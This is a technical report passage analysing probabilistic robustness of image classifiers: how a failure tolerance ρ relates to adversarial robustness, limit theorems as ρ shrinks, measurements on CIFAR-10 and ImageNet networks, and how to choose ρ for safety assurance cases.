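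### Two Gaussian classes and the jump at ρ = 0

Robey and colleagues extend the cap calculation from a fixed classifier to the best attainable classifier in a textbook problem. Their Proposition 4.1 is the main theoretical support for the claim that a small tolerance removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Inputs in classes +1 and −1 follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ, respectively, and variance 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniform on the Euclidean ball of radius ε, where ε < ‖μ‖. Let π be the share of inputs in class +1 and q = ln[(1 − π)/π]. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error, predicts the sign of x·μ − q/2.

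For a linear classifier, an input passes at tolerance ρ if it lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least v_ρ. Demanding that extra distance has the same effect on the error rate as moving the two class means towards each other by v_ρ and then counting ordinary errors. The best linear classifier under the tolerance is therefore the Bayes classifier for the shifted problem, the sign of

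x·μ(1 − v_ρ/‖μ‖) − q/2.

(The one-dimensional step of the published proof writes ρ where v_ρ belongs.) The shift is zero at ρ = 1/2, which gives the ordinary Bayes classifier, and ε at ρ = 0, which gives the best adversarially robust one. For any fixed ρ in between, the shift is about εz/√d. The lowest attainable probabilistic risk (the share of inputs that fail at tolerance ρ) then exceeds the lowest clean error by an amount of order 1/√d, whereas at ρ = 0 the excess is a constant that doesn't shrink with d. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition and find the same one in linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

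For example, if ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and the classes are equally common, a linear classifier's risk is Φ(−(2 − v_ρ)) (own calculation).

| What counts as an error | Required distance v_ρ | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The clean input is wrong | 0 | 2.3% |
| More than 1% of perturbations are wrong, d = 3,072 | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| More than 10⁻⁹ of perturbations are wrong, d = 3,072 | 0.108 | 2.9% |
| More than 1% of perturbations are wrong, d = 3 | 0.88 | 13.2% |
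| Any perturbation is wrong | 1 | 15.9% |

With balanced classes, q is zero, and multiplying x·μ by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the Bayes, probabilistically robust and adversarially robust classifiers are the same. The table therefore shows one classifier measured by five standards. Its error rises by 0.2 percentage points if it must be correct on 99% of perturbations, and by 13.6 if it must be correct on all of them. Tolerating some errors closes this gap only by making the standard easier to meet, and an attacker who can move inputs by ε still causes an error on 15.9% of them.

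The classifiers do differ when one class is rarer. Suppose class +1 makes up 10% of the inputs and d = 3,072 (own calculation).

| Classifier optimised for | Clean error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1.22% | 8.7% |
| ρ = 0.01 | 1.22% | 8.7% |
| Every perturbation | 1.92% | 7.0% |

Here adversarial robustness raises clean error by 0.7 points and lowers adversarial risk by 1.7 points. A tolerance of 1% gives almost the Bayes classifier, so it avoids the increase in clean error but also misses the reduction in adversarial risk.

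The jump at ρ = 0 also depends on the order of the limits. It appears when ρ stays fixed while d grows without end. In any one dimension v_ρ rises continuously to ε as ρ falls to zero, and the risk rises with it. The rise merely happens at tolerances too small to measure: for d = 3,072 and ε = 1, half the shift is still missing at 10⁻¹⁹⁴. (What happens to optimal classifiers more generally as ρ shrinks is the subject of the next section.)

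The 1/√d rate also assumes a fixed Euclidean radius. If the noise instead fills a cube of fixed side, its standard deviation along any direction is ε/√3 in any dimension. The margin needed to meet the tolerance then stays constant as d grows, while the worst-case perturbation along a typical direction grows like √d. Their ratio is of the same order as before, but the gap to clean accuracy no longer vanishes.

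### What curvature changes

Without the assumption of flatness, a failure probability of ρ barely limits the distance to the nearest error. The thin spike in Bungert and colleagues' example reaches the input itself, yet it can fill less than any chosen fraction ρ of the ball. The errors could also all lie in a thin shell just inside the ball's surface. A shell that holds a fraction ρ of the volume begins at radius ε(1 − ρ)^(1/d), which is 0.999997ε for d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so even an input that fails on 99% of perturbations could have its nearest error 0.998ε away (own calculation).

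If either the misclassified region or the correctly classified region is convex, we can tell which side of the flat value v_ρ the nearest error falls on. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Consider the plane that passes through the nearest error at right angles to the line from x. If the misclassified region is convex, all the errors lie in the cap beyond this plane, so the cap's share is at least ρ and the nearest error is at most v_ρ away. If the correctly classified region is convex, the cap contains only errors, so its share is at most ρ and the nearest error is at least v_ρ away (own calculation). For the same ρ, a boundary that wraps around the input therefore gives more protection from an attacker than a flat one, while a boundary that bulges towards the input gives less.

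v_ρ is a fair estimate only if, over the distance the noise covers, the boundary bends by much less than t, the distance to the nearest error. Noise strong enough to reach a flat boundary regularly has a length of about t√d, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over that length, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about (t√d)²/2R = dt²/2R. This is small compared with t only if R is much larger than dt/2, which is about 1,500t for a CIFAR-10 image (own calculation).

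*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) turns this into a theorem about how far one must travel in a random direction to change the label. For linear classifiers, this distance is √d times the distance to the nearest change of label, with upper and lower bounds that hold with high probability. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), had related random and worst-case robustness for linear classifiers only. The 2016 theorem extends the relation to curved boundaries whose radius of curvature exceeds a multiple of d times the nearest distance. For purely random noise with d = 3,072 and a 20% chance that the bounds fail, the radius must be about 17 million times the nearest distance (own calculation). The theorem's guarantee therefore covers only boundaries far flatter than the rough argument requires.

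Franceschi and colleagues' condition requires the boundary to stay between two parallel planes near the closest error and all the way out to the noise radius, which may be hundreds of times as far away as the error. The condition is not stated in terms of curvature.

Fawzi and colleagues also analyze an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest successful perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, the nearest error in the subspace is therefore about ten times as far away as the nearest error overall, whatever d is. Few real disturbances are perfectly random in every dimension, so passing a test with independent noise is limited evidence of robustness to them.

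### Bounds that hold for any boundary

Some results need no assumption about the boundary at all. They achieve this by measuring the distance from a different starting point.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every channel to one image. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane, the plane is at distance σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) from the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.01 that is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then says that, for an error set of any shape,

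median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p),

with equality for a half-space. This is an upper limit on robustness. Given the error rate, half of the noisy copies must have an error at least this close, and no cleverly shaped boundary can avoid it.

However, the inequality applies only to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre, so it doesn't prove that a classifier with errors in noise has adversarial examples near its clean inputs. In the shell case, where the only errors are the 1% of noisy copies furthest from the image, the clean image is 5.7 away from the nearest error. Half of the noisy copies are still within about 0.16 of an error (own calculation), which is inside the limit of 0.23.

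Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove a similar bound for random data points. Their two classes are spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√d. This is again an upper bound, and the average distance is largest when the errors form a cap. Here p is the ordinary test error, measured on unperturbed inputs.

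The experiments on these spheres show that, with a curved boundary, errors can lie close to typical points even when the error rate is tiny. A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no error on 20 million test points. An attack that moved only along the spheres still found errors on the inner one at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. A simpler network had an ellipsoid as its boundary, so it could be checked exactly for errors. After training on a million points, 325 of its 500 axes had lengths that allowed errors, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption for the same set-up gives 394 axes and 10⁻¹¹.) On a typical point the faults in different directions cancel out, but an attacker can pick a direction in which they don't.

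Gilmer and colleagues' results on MNIST handwritten digits cast doubt on how far the sphere bound carries over to real data. They constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the data and is an average distance of 6.59 from a data point. A trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. Another half-space, along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained 0.01% of the data and was just 0.084 away. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the error rate alone doesn't determine the distance to the nearest error.

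All such arguments assume that the classifier already makes some errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives a contrasting result that covers classifiers with no test error, for which the geometry of the problem alone produces adversarial examples.

### Measurements on trained networks

Early tests on real networks supported the flat picture. Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest label-changing perturbation within random subspaces for four networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the subspace had a hundredth of the dimensions, the average distance was between 4% and 10% above the prediction of √(d/m) times the unrestricted distance. Their results table doesn't test purely random noise, because its smallest subspaces still have about 1,500 dimensions for a large image.

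Franceschi and colleagues tested this with the VGG-19 network on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. They increased the noise until 1.5% of perturbations changed the label, and found that a formula based on the nearest error predicted the radius of that noise well for several norms. The formula also predicted how coarsely one can round an image's brightness values before the label changes. Most images kept their label when stored at around 3 bits per value, even though this rounding altered them far more than the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

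For each test image, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the half-space prediction. Training on noise and adversarial training both improved the two measures. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction. Its nearest errors were farther away than predicted, as one would expect if the decision boundary wraps partly around the input.

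The half-space prediction can be far off for individual images, though. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The half-space formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The half-space approximation also failed for an adversarially trained MNIST network. The network resisted small worst-case changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its inputs, which makes its response far from linear.

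Sutton, Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct later test in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). For each image on which an attack could fool the network, they recorded the Euclidean size of the smallest successful perturbation found. They then drew 2,000 perturbations uniformly from a ball several times that size and checked whether any caused an error. In the table below, each network for the two smaller datasets separated one pair of classes, and the measured figures for those datasets are medians over several pairs. The third column gives the share of images that would show at least one error if every boundary were flat (own calculation).

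| Test images | Noise radius, as a multiple of the attack | Flat prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (d = 784) | 5 | 0.002% | 13.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 99% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 5 | practically 0 | 2.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.003% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network (d = 150,528) | 10 | practically 0 | 2.5% |

In a ball five times the size of a successful attack, 2,000 random perturbations produced no error for about 97% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. An image with a failure probability of 1% would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of showing no error in 2,000 draws, so these images almost certainly pass at ρ = 0.01, even though an attack succeeds at a fifth of the ball's radius. This result agrees with Sutton and colleagues' proof that, for a flat boundary, the chance of hitting a nearby error at random falls exponentially with the dimension.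 They also describe an exception in which typical inputs move ever closer to the boundary as the dimension grows and random noise keeps causing errors at a constant rate, so the effect needs some margin between the data and the boundary.

The prediction from a flat boundary fits badly in detail. At ten times the attack size, many more CIFAR-10 images showed errors than a flat boundary would produce. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were about 0.6 of the recorded one, a flat boundary would yield roughly the measured 40% (own calculation). Another possible reason is that boundaries bend towards the input. For Fashion-MNIST, fewer images showed errors at ten times the attack size than predicted. An overestimated distance cannot explain this, because a closer plane would produce still more errors. Some of those images must have less error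 volume around them than a half-space would give.

For someone who has measured only the failure probability, v_ρ is thus a rough guide to where an attacker would succeed, and it can be wrong in either direction. Attacking the same inputs gives more reliable information, because each success is an actual error at a known distance.

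## What happens to the optimal classifier as the tolerance goes to zero

Robey and colleagues present ρ as an adjustable tolerance, with adversarial robustness at ρ = 0. The geometry above assumed a fixed decision boundary, but training determines the boundary, and the best classifier under a tolerance may make errors wherever the tolerance leaves them unpenalised. The claim that probabilistic robustness becomes adversarial robustness as ρ falls can therefore mean three things. It can mean that the loss of one fixed classifier approaches its worst-case loss, which nearly always happens. It can also mean that the lowest attainable risk (the average loss over inputs) approaches the lowest adversarial risk, which happens under mild conditions. Finally, it can mean that the minimisers, the classifiers with the lowest risk, approach adversarially robust ones, which can fail to happen.

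### One fixed classifier

Lowering ρ can only raise the ρ-essential supremum, because fewer perturbations are exempt. As ρ goes to zero, its limit is the essential supremum. For the 0-1 loss, this limit is 1 if p(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, whereas the adversarial loss is 1 if the ball contains any error.

The two agree if r gives positive probability to every open region of the ball and every error has a small open region of errors around it. Uniform noise meets the first condition. A network with continuous scores meets the second wherever a wrong class has strictly the highest score.

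They can differ when the errors occupy a set of probability zero, as in Bungert and colleagues' example of a single misclassified data point. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, one of each class, whose balls don't overlap, and the classifier mislabels only one point in the two balls. The table shows the limits at ρ = 0 of the original risk and of the repaired risk, which also counts inputs that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation. The second row is this report's own calculation.

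| Position of the extra error | Original risk | Repaired risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on one of the inputs | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Elsewhere in that input's ball | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the noise always stays within the ball, then for every classifier the original risk is the lowest of the three and the adversarial risk is the highest.

### The lowest attainable risk

As ρ goes to zero, the lowest risk in a family of classifiers may not converge to the lowest adversarial risk, even if each classifier's loss converges to its worst case. Suppose there is a single input, and the nth classifier in the family mislabels only a ball of radius ε/n near it. Uniform noise lands in that ball with probability 1/nᵈ. Each classifier has an adversarial loss of 1, and its thresholded loss is also 1 once ρ falls below 1/nᵈ. But at any fixed positive ρ, the classifiers with large enough n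 have a thresholded loss of 0. The lowest risk in the family is therefore 0 for every positive ρ and 1 in the adversarial problem (own calculation).

Theorem 6 of Bungert and colleagues rules this out when there are two classes and every measurable classifier is available, which in effect means any division of the input space to whose parts one can assign probabilities. The theorem places three conditions on the noise:

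- The noise never leaves the ε-ball.
- It reaches every open region of the ball with positive probability.
- If the noise around one input has probability zero of hitting some part of that input's ball, the noise around every other input also has probability zero of hitting that part.

Uniform noise satisfies all three. The lowest ramp risk then converges to the lowest adversarial risk as ρ goes to zero, with or without the repair.

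The proof uses Γ-convergence. The objectives F_ρ Γ-converge to F as ρ → 0 if two conditions hold. First, whenever classifiers u_ρ converge to u, the limiting values of F_ρ(u_ρ) are at least F(u). Second, for every u, there is a sequence u_ρ converging to u for which F_ρ(u_ρ) converges to F(u). If every sequence of candidate classifiers also has a convergent subsequence, then the minimum values of F_ρ converge to the minimum of F, and any limit of minimisers of F_ρ minimises F.

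Here F is the essential-supremum risk, so reaching the adversarial risk takes one more step. Bungert and colleagues show that relabelling a set of points that the noise hits with probability zero can make the maximum over each ball equal the essential supremum. Any risk attainable with the essential supremum is therefore attainable against an adversary. The family in the example doesn't allow such relabelling. If it also included the classifier with no errors, the lowest adversarial risk would be 0, the same as the lowest probabilistic risk at every positive ρ.

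The theorem covers neither the hard threshold nor a fixed family of networks. For the hard threshold, a short argument fills the gap. For any failure probability p,

min{p/√ρ, 1} − √ρ ≤ 1[p > ρ] ≤ min{p/ρ, 1}.

The left inequality holds because, when p ≤ ρ, the ramp at tolerance √ρ is at most √ρ. The thresholded loss therefore lies between two quantities whose lowest risks both converge to the lowest adversarial risk, so its lowest risk does too (own calculation). No such argument covers a fixed network architecture, where the best risk might behave as in the family above.

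The jump at ρ = 0 in the Gaussian problem, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates, is consistent with Theorem 6 because the jump appears only as the dimension grows, while Theorem 6 applies to a fixed dimension.

### The classifiers that attain it

Bungert and colleagues use three points on a line to show that a classifier can be optimal for every small ρ without being adversarially optimal. The following positions satisfy their conditions when ε = 1 and the noise is uniform.

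| Input | Position | Class | Share of the data | Interval the noise covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 40% | −1 to 1 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| x₃ | 2.4 | 1 | 40% | 1.4 to 3.4 |

The inputs x₂ and x₃ belong to different classes, but their intervals overlap between 1.4 and 1.8, so no classifier can be adversarially robust at both. Giving up robustness at x₂ adds the least risk, because x₂ makes up only 20% of the data. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore 20%, and a classifier attains it exactly when it assigns class 0 to the whole interval of x₁ and class 1 to the whole interval of x₃. Every such classifier still labels x₂ itself correctly, because x₂ = 0.8 lies in the interval of x₁.

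Suppose the classifier assigns the single point 0.8 to class 1. The noise around x₁ has probability zero of hitting that point, so x₁ still has a failure probability of 0. The classifier now mislabels x₂, but x₂ had already failed because 20% of its perturbations land in the overlap, so its loss was 1 and can't rise. The repair makes no difference, because it penalizes a clean error only at inputs that would otherwise pass.

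| Classifier | Clean error | Ramp risk for any ρ up to 0.2 | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 between 1.4 and 3.4 only | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, and also at the point 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Both classifiers have the lowest possible ramp risk at every positive ρ up to 0.2 (own calculation). The second remains optimal as ρ goes to zero, although it misclassifies a fifth of the clean data for no benefit and has an adversarial risk three times the minimum.

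A network with continuous scores can't mislabel a single isolated point by a clear margin, but the hard threshold also tolerates errors on a small interval. At ρ = 0.01, a classifier could assign class 1 to an interval of width 0.02 around 0.8. It would then misclassify exactly 1% of the perturbations of x₁, which the threshold allows, so the risk would stay at its minimum of 20%. But the ramp loss would rise by 40 percentage points, because x₁ would have a loss of 1 instead of 0 (own calculation).

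To restore convergence, Bungert and colleagues require the noise around each input to have a positive probability of hitting any part of the input's ball that contains a positive share of the data. Uniform noise violates this condition on any finite data set, because single points carry positive weight. It satisfies the condition if the data have a density, because no single point has positive weight (own calculation).

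For finite data, Bungert and colleagues suggest drawing half of the perturbations uniformly and the other half from the data points inside the ball. In the example, the noise around x₁ would land on x₂ with probability 1/6, since x₂ holds a third of the data in that ball. The classifier with the extra error would then fail at x₁ for any ρ below 1/6, raising its risk from 20% to 60% (own calculation).

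With this extra condition, Theorem 7 covers minimisers of both the original and the repaired ramp risk. If the minimisers converge as ρ goes to zero, and their limit gives each point a definite label, then that limit agrees with an adversarially optimal classifier except on a set that the data and the noise both hit with probability zero. The theorem doesn't exclude a sequence of minimisers that keeps switching between different optimal classifiers, or one that divides a region into ever finer stripes.

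### Large tolerances

For the 0-1 loss, setting ρ = 1/2 does not recover the average case, although Robey and colleagues state that it does when the noise is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian noise are. If an input has a failure probability of 0.3, its thresholded loss at ρ = 1/2 is 0, but its average loss is 0.3. If the failure probability is 0.6, the two losses are 1 and 0.6.

The statement confuses the distribution of the perturbation with the distribution of the loss. At ρ = 1/2 the ρ-essential supremum is a median of the loss. The median equals the mean if the loss is, for example, a linear function of a symmetric perturbation, but a classification loss rarely has that form. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't approach the average for general noise, and they define the problem at ρ = 1 as the average-case problem. They consider the mismatch harmless because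 they are interested in tolerances near zero. Their training method avoids the mismatch because it minimises CVaR, which equals the mean loss at ρ = 1.

But this mean is taken over noisy inputs, while the standard risk in machine learning is the error on clean ones. Bungert and colleagues examine whether any setting of the ramp recovers the standard risk. They let ρ grow past 1, where it still makes sense as the divisor in min{p(x)/ρ, 1} but is no longer a tolerance. The losses below are for an input with a failure probability of 0.3 (own calculation).

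| ρ | Original loss | Repaired loss if the clean input is right | Repaired loss if the clean input is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Limit as ρ grows | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The repaired loss becomes the clean 0-1 loss, whereas the original loss vanishes for every classifier. No value of ρ turns the original loss into the standard risk. Bungert and colleagues conclude that only the repaired version interpolates between standard and adversarial training.

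### A penalty on the decision boundary

The adversarial risk is the clean error plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. If ε is small and the boundary is smooth, these inputs form a thin band along the boundary. Their share is roughly ε times the boundary's length (surface area in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data along it. Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries, especially where they run through dense data.

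The repaired probabilistic risk has the same form, but its second term counts only correctly classified inputs with p(x) > ρ. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for a fixed smooth boundary and continuous data densities, this term divided by ε converges to a multiple of the same weighted length as ε goes to zero. The multiple is

σ = ∫₀¹ Ψ(C(t)) dt,

where C(t) is the share of a ball of radius 1 that lies beyond a plane at distance t from its centre, and Ψ is the threshold or the ramp. This formula is for uniform noise in a Euclidean ball.

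With the hard threshold, Ψ(C(t)) is 1 until C(t) falls to ρ and 0 after that, so σ equals v_ρ/ε, the relative distance to the nearest error for a flat boundary. For small radii, a tolerance of ρ therefore penalises the boundary as much as adversarial training with radius v_ρ. All values in the table are our own calculations.

| ρ | Threshold, d = 3 | Ramp, d = 3 | Threshold, d = 3,072 | Ramp, d = 3,072 |
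|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.014 |

For an input of CIFAR-10 size, a 1% tolerance reduces the adversarial penalty to about a twenty-fourth. When ρ ≥ 1/2, the threshold gives no penalty, because a nearly flat boundary never puts more than half the ball on the wrong side of a correctly classified input. Bungert and colleagues note that the ramp corrects this degeneracy.

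The ramp term also behaves like a perimeter when ε isn't small. A perimeter should be submodular, which means that for any two regions, the perimeters of their union and intersection add up to no more than the sum of the two regions' perimeters. Bungert and colleagues prove this for the ramp, but the hard threshold violates it. Suppose two separate spots of errors each fill a share ρ of the ball around a correctly classified input. Either spot alone adds no penalty, but together they fill 2ρ and the input is penalized (own calculation).

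The length penalty matters most when several classifiers tie for the lowest clean error. Bungert and Stinson proved that, as ε goes to zero, adversarially optimal classifiers approach one with the shortest weighted boundary among those tied. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the Γ-convergence proof behind this result from Euclidean balls to balls in any norm, under stronger assumptions on the data. For the probabilistic penalty, Bungert and colleagues have shown only half of what Γ-convergence requires, which is not yet enough to conclude that probabilistic training selects the shortest boundary.

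### Whether an optimal classifier exists

All this assumes that some classifier attains the lowest risk. Bungert and colleagues prove this for the ramp and any data distribution. They first consider soft classifiers, which give each point a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. A best soft classifier exists because every sequence of soft classifiers has a subsequence that converges in a suitable sense. They then turn this soft classifier into an ordinary one by assigning class 1 wherever the number reaches some cut-off. Because the ramp is concave, almost every cut-off gives a classifier with the lowest possible risk.

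The last step fails for the hard threshold. In the example of two inputs with overlapping balls, a soft classifier that gives 0.5 to every point of the overlap has zero risk. Applying any cut-off to this classifier assigns the whole overlap to one class, so the fraction of errors around the other input exceeds the tolerance and the risk rises to 1/2. The striped classifiers in that example still have zero risk, so only the method of proof fails.

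For a finite data set and uniform noise, cut-offs are unnecessary. Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that some division of the space into two classes has the same average over the noise as the soft classifier at every input. Single points have probability zero under the noise, so the labels at the inputs themselves can then be set correctly without changing these averages. An optimal classifier therefore exists for the hard threshold too (own calculation). The difficulty remains for continuous data distributions. Morris and Murray (2024) note in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that existence was still unproved for both the original and the repaired problem.

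Bungert and colleagues also prove that an optimal classifier exists within restricted families of soft classifiers, such as neural networks of a given architecture with continuous activations and bounded weights. This result does include the hard threshold. The weights must be bounded because a network such as tanh(wx) approaches a sudden jump as w grows, and the jump lies outside the family. The soft problem compares ρ with the average score that the network gives to the wrong class under noise, rather than with the probability of a wrong label.

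### How fast the limits are approached

The known rates of convergence are for a shrinking radius. Morris and Murray hold ρ fixed and let ε go to zero. If the data densities are continuous and bounded and cross cleanly at the Bayes boundary, any minimisers of the repaired hard-threshold risk approach the Bayes classifier within every bounded region, apart from sets of probability zero. The distance between the two classifiers' class-1 regions, measured as the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other, is at most of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For d = 3,072 this bound is almost uninformative, since ε would have to shrink to about 10⁻⁹²⁵ for ε^(1/(d+2)) to fall to one half (own calculation). Morris and Murray expected the true rate to be of order ε.

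For plain adversarial training, the earlier claim holds when the boundary is smooth. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the rate is of order ε for smooth Bayes boundaries and √ε for boundaries with corners. The exponents don't depend on the dimension, though the constants do. Their theorem doesn't cover the probabilistic version.

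Neither paper lets ρ go to zero, and Theorem 6 of Bungert and colleagues gives no convergence rate. The Gaussian problem with linear classifiers gives an idea of the rate to expect. When ρ is tiny, the gap to the lowest adversarial risk is proportional to ε − v_ρ, which shrinks like ρ^(2/(d+1)). Halving the gap therefore requires dividing ρ by 4 in three dimensions, and by about 10⁴⁶² in 3,072 dimensions (own calculation).

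In experiments at practical tolerances, classifiers do not become steadily more adversarially robust as the tolerance shrinks. Bungert and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the repaired loss and attacked them with PGD. At training tolerances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, the adversarial accuracy was 1.93%, 11.80%, 0.14% and 0.15%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell from 91.51% to 80.65% over the same range.

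## Choosing the tolerance and reading what it means

The value of ρ has to come from the application, because neither the geometry nor the limit theorems determine it. An evaluator can derive it in four steps: establish whether perturbations are random or chosen by someone, pick r and ε from evidence about the setting, calculate ρ from an acceptable failure rate, and state what share of inputs must pass.

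### Chance or choice

If someone gains from an error and can influence the input, the evaluator needs an adversarial test, whatever the value of ρ. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) likewise presents its measure, the average error under noise, as a complement to adversarial risk. A road sign can collect both dirt and malicious stickers, so a classifier that reads road signs needs a separate requirement for each.

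It also matters how often the perturbation changes. Sensor noise changes with every frame, but a scratch on a lens stays. If an input has a failure probability of 0.01 and the noise is fresh each time, every camera misclassifies it in about one frame in a hundred. If 1,000 cameras each have a permanent defect drawn from r, about ten of them get that input wrong every time and the rest never do.

Repeating a classification helps only if the noise is fresh each time. A majority vote over five frames with independent noise cuts a failure probability of 0.01 to about 0.00001, but it raises one of 0.6 to 0.68 (own calculation). Voting therefore helps the inputs that pass but makes the worst ones fail more often, which is a good reason to set a tolerance for each input and not only for the average.

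### Evidence for the radius and the distribution

Zhao recommends that r reflect the conditions of actual use, that ε come from the system's specification, and that an error count only if it corresponds to a failure of the system. Restricting which errors count can change p(x) a good deal. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single correct label with a set of acceptable ones. Classifying a car as a truck is then not an error if a self-driving vehicle would avoid both, but classifying it as a plane still is.

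Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, derive an upper limit for ε from the data. They estimate how far apart inputs of different classes lie and keep the radius small enough that one true label should hold throughout each ball. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.106 and they used 0.1, about three times the customary 8/255. The limit keeps an evaluator from counting correct answers as errors, but it doesn't show how large disturbances are in actual use. An evaluator could measure their size from repeated photographs of the same scene or repeated scans of the same slide, which would also provide samples of r.

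The radius ε can matter more than the tolerance ρ, so evaluators who deliberate over ρ but copy ε from earlier papers are focusing on the wrong choice. Huang and colleagues measured the largest maximum-norm radius at which correctly classified CIFAR-10 images still met a given tolerance. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the average was 59.47 brightness steps at ρ = 0.01 and 73.49 at ρ = 0.2, so a twentyfold looser tolerance increased the radius by only 24%. For three other networks the increase was between 37% and 74%, and the four networks ranked in the same order at every tolerance tested (own calculation). By comparison, Wang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 89.4% under uniform noise of radius 8/255 and 57.6% at about three times that radius.

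### From a failure budget to a tolerance

The earlier lower limit on average accuracy, 89.1% for a ProbAcc(0.01) of 90%, is an instance of a general rule. If a share η of inputs fails the test and may be wrong under every perturbation, then

overall error rate under r ≤ η + (1 − η)ρ.

If the application can accept an overall error rate of B, the bound is low enough when ρ is at most (B − η)/(1 − η). If η exceeds B, the bound exceeds B even when ρ is zero.

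The network that Robey and colleagues trained for probabilistic robustness shows how the two terms trade off. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Tolerance ρ | Share of CIFAR-10 images that fail, η | Bound on the overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.55% | 17.7% |
| 0.05 | 9.37% | 13.9% |
| 0.01 | 11.45% | 12.3% |

The measured error under noise was 6.23%, about half the best of these bounds. At ρ = 0.01, the failing images account for 11.45 of the bound's 12.3 percentage points, so a smaller tolerance would hardly improve it. Combining all three rows lowers the bound to 9.6% (own calculation), because images that pass at 0.05 but not at 0.01, for example, can each contribute an error rate of at most 5%. This is a practical reason to publish ProbAcc at several tolerances.

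Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use arithmetic of the same form one level up. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must stay below 0.002. Tests cover only the intended setting, public streets in Germany, so they assume that the component always fails outside it. If 0.05% of images come from outside, the failure rate inside may be at most

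(0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

Kläs and colleagues apply this limit to an average over images. A per-input tolerance requires splitting the limit again, between the share of images that may fail the test and ρ. If up to 0.1% of the images inside the setting may fail, ρ must be about 0.0005 (own calculation). That is a twentieth of the strictest tolerance that Robey and colleagues report. Their best network also fails on more than a hundred times the share of images allowed here.

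The 0.002 might come from a probabilistic safety target. Kläs and colleagues explain that standards such as IEC 61508 set these targets for a whole safety function, as a failure rate if it runs continuously or a failure probability if it acts on demand. The standards set none for software, because software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so its faults are systematic and not random. Kläs and colleagues argue that learned components should have a target anyway, because faults are likely to remain in them and good techniques exist for estimating how often inputs will trigger those faults.

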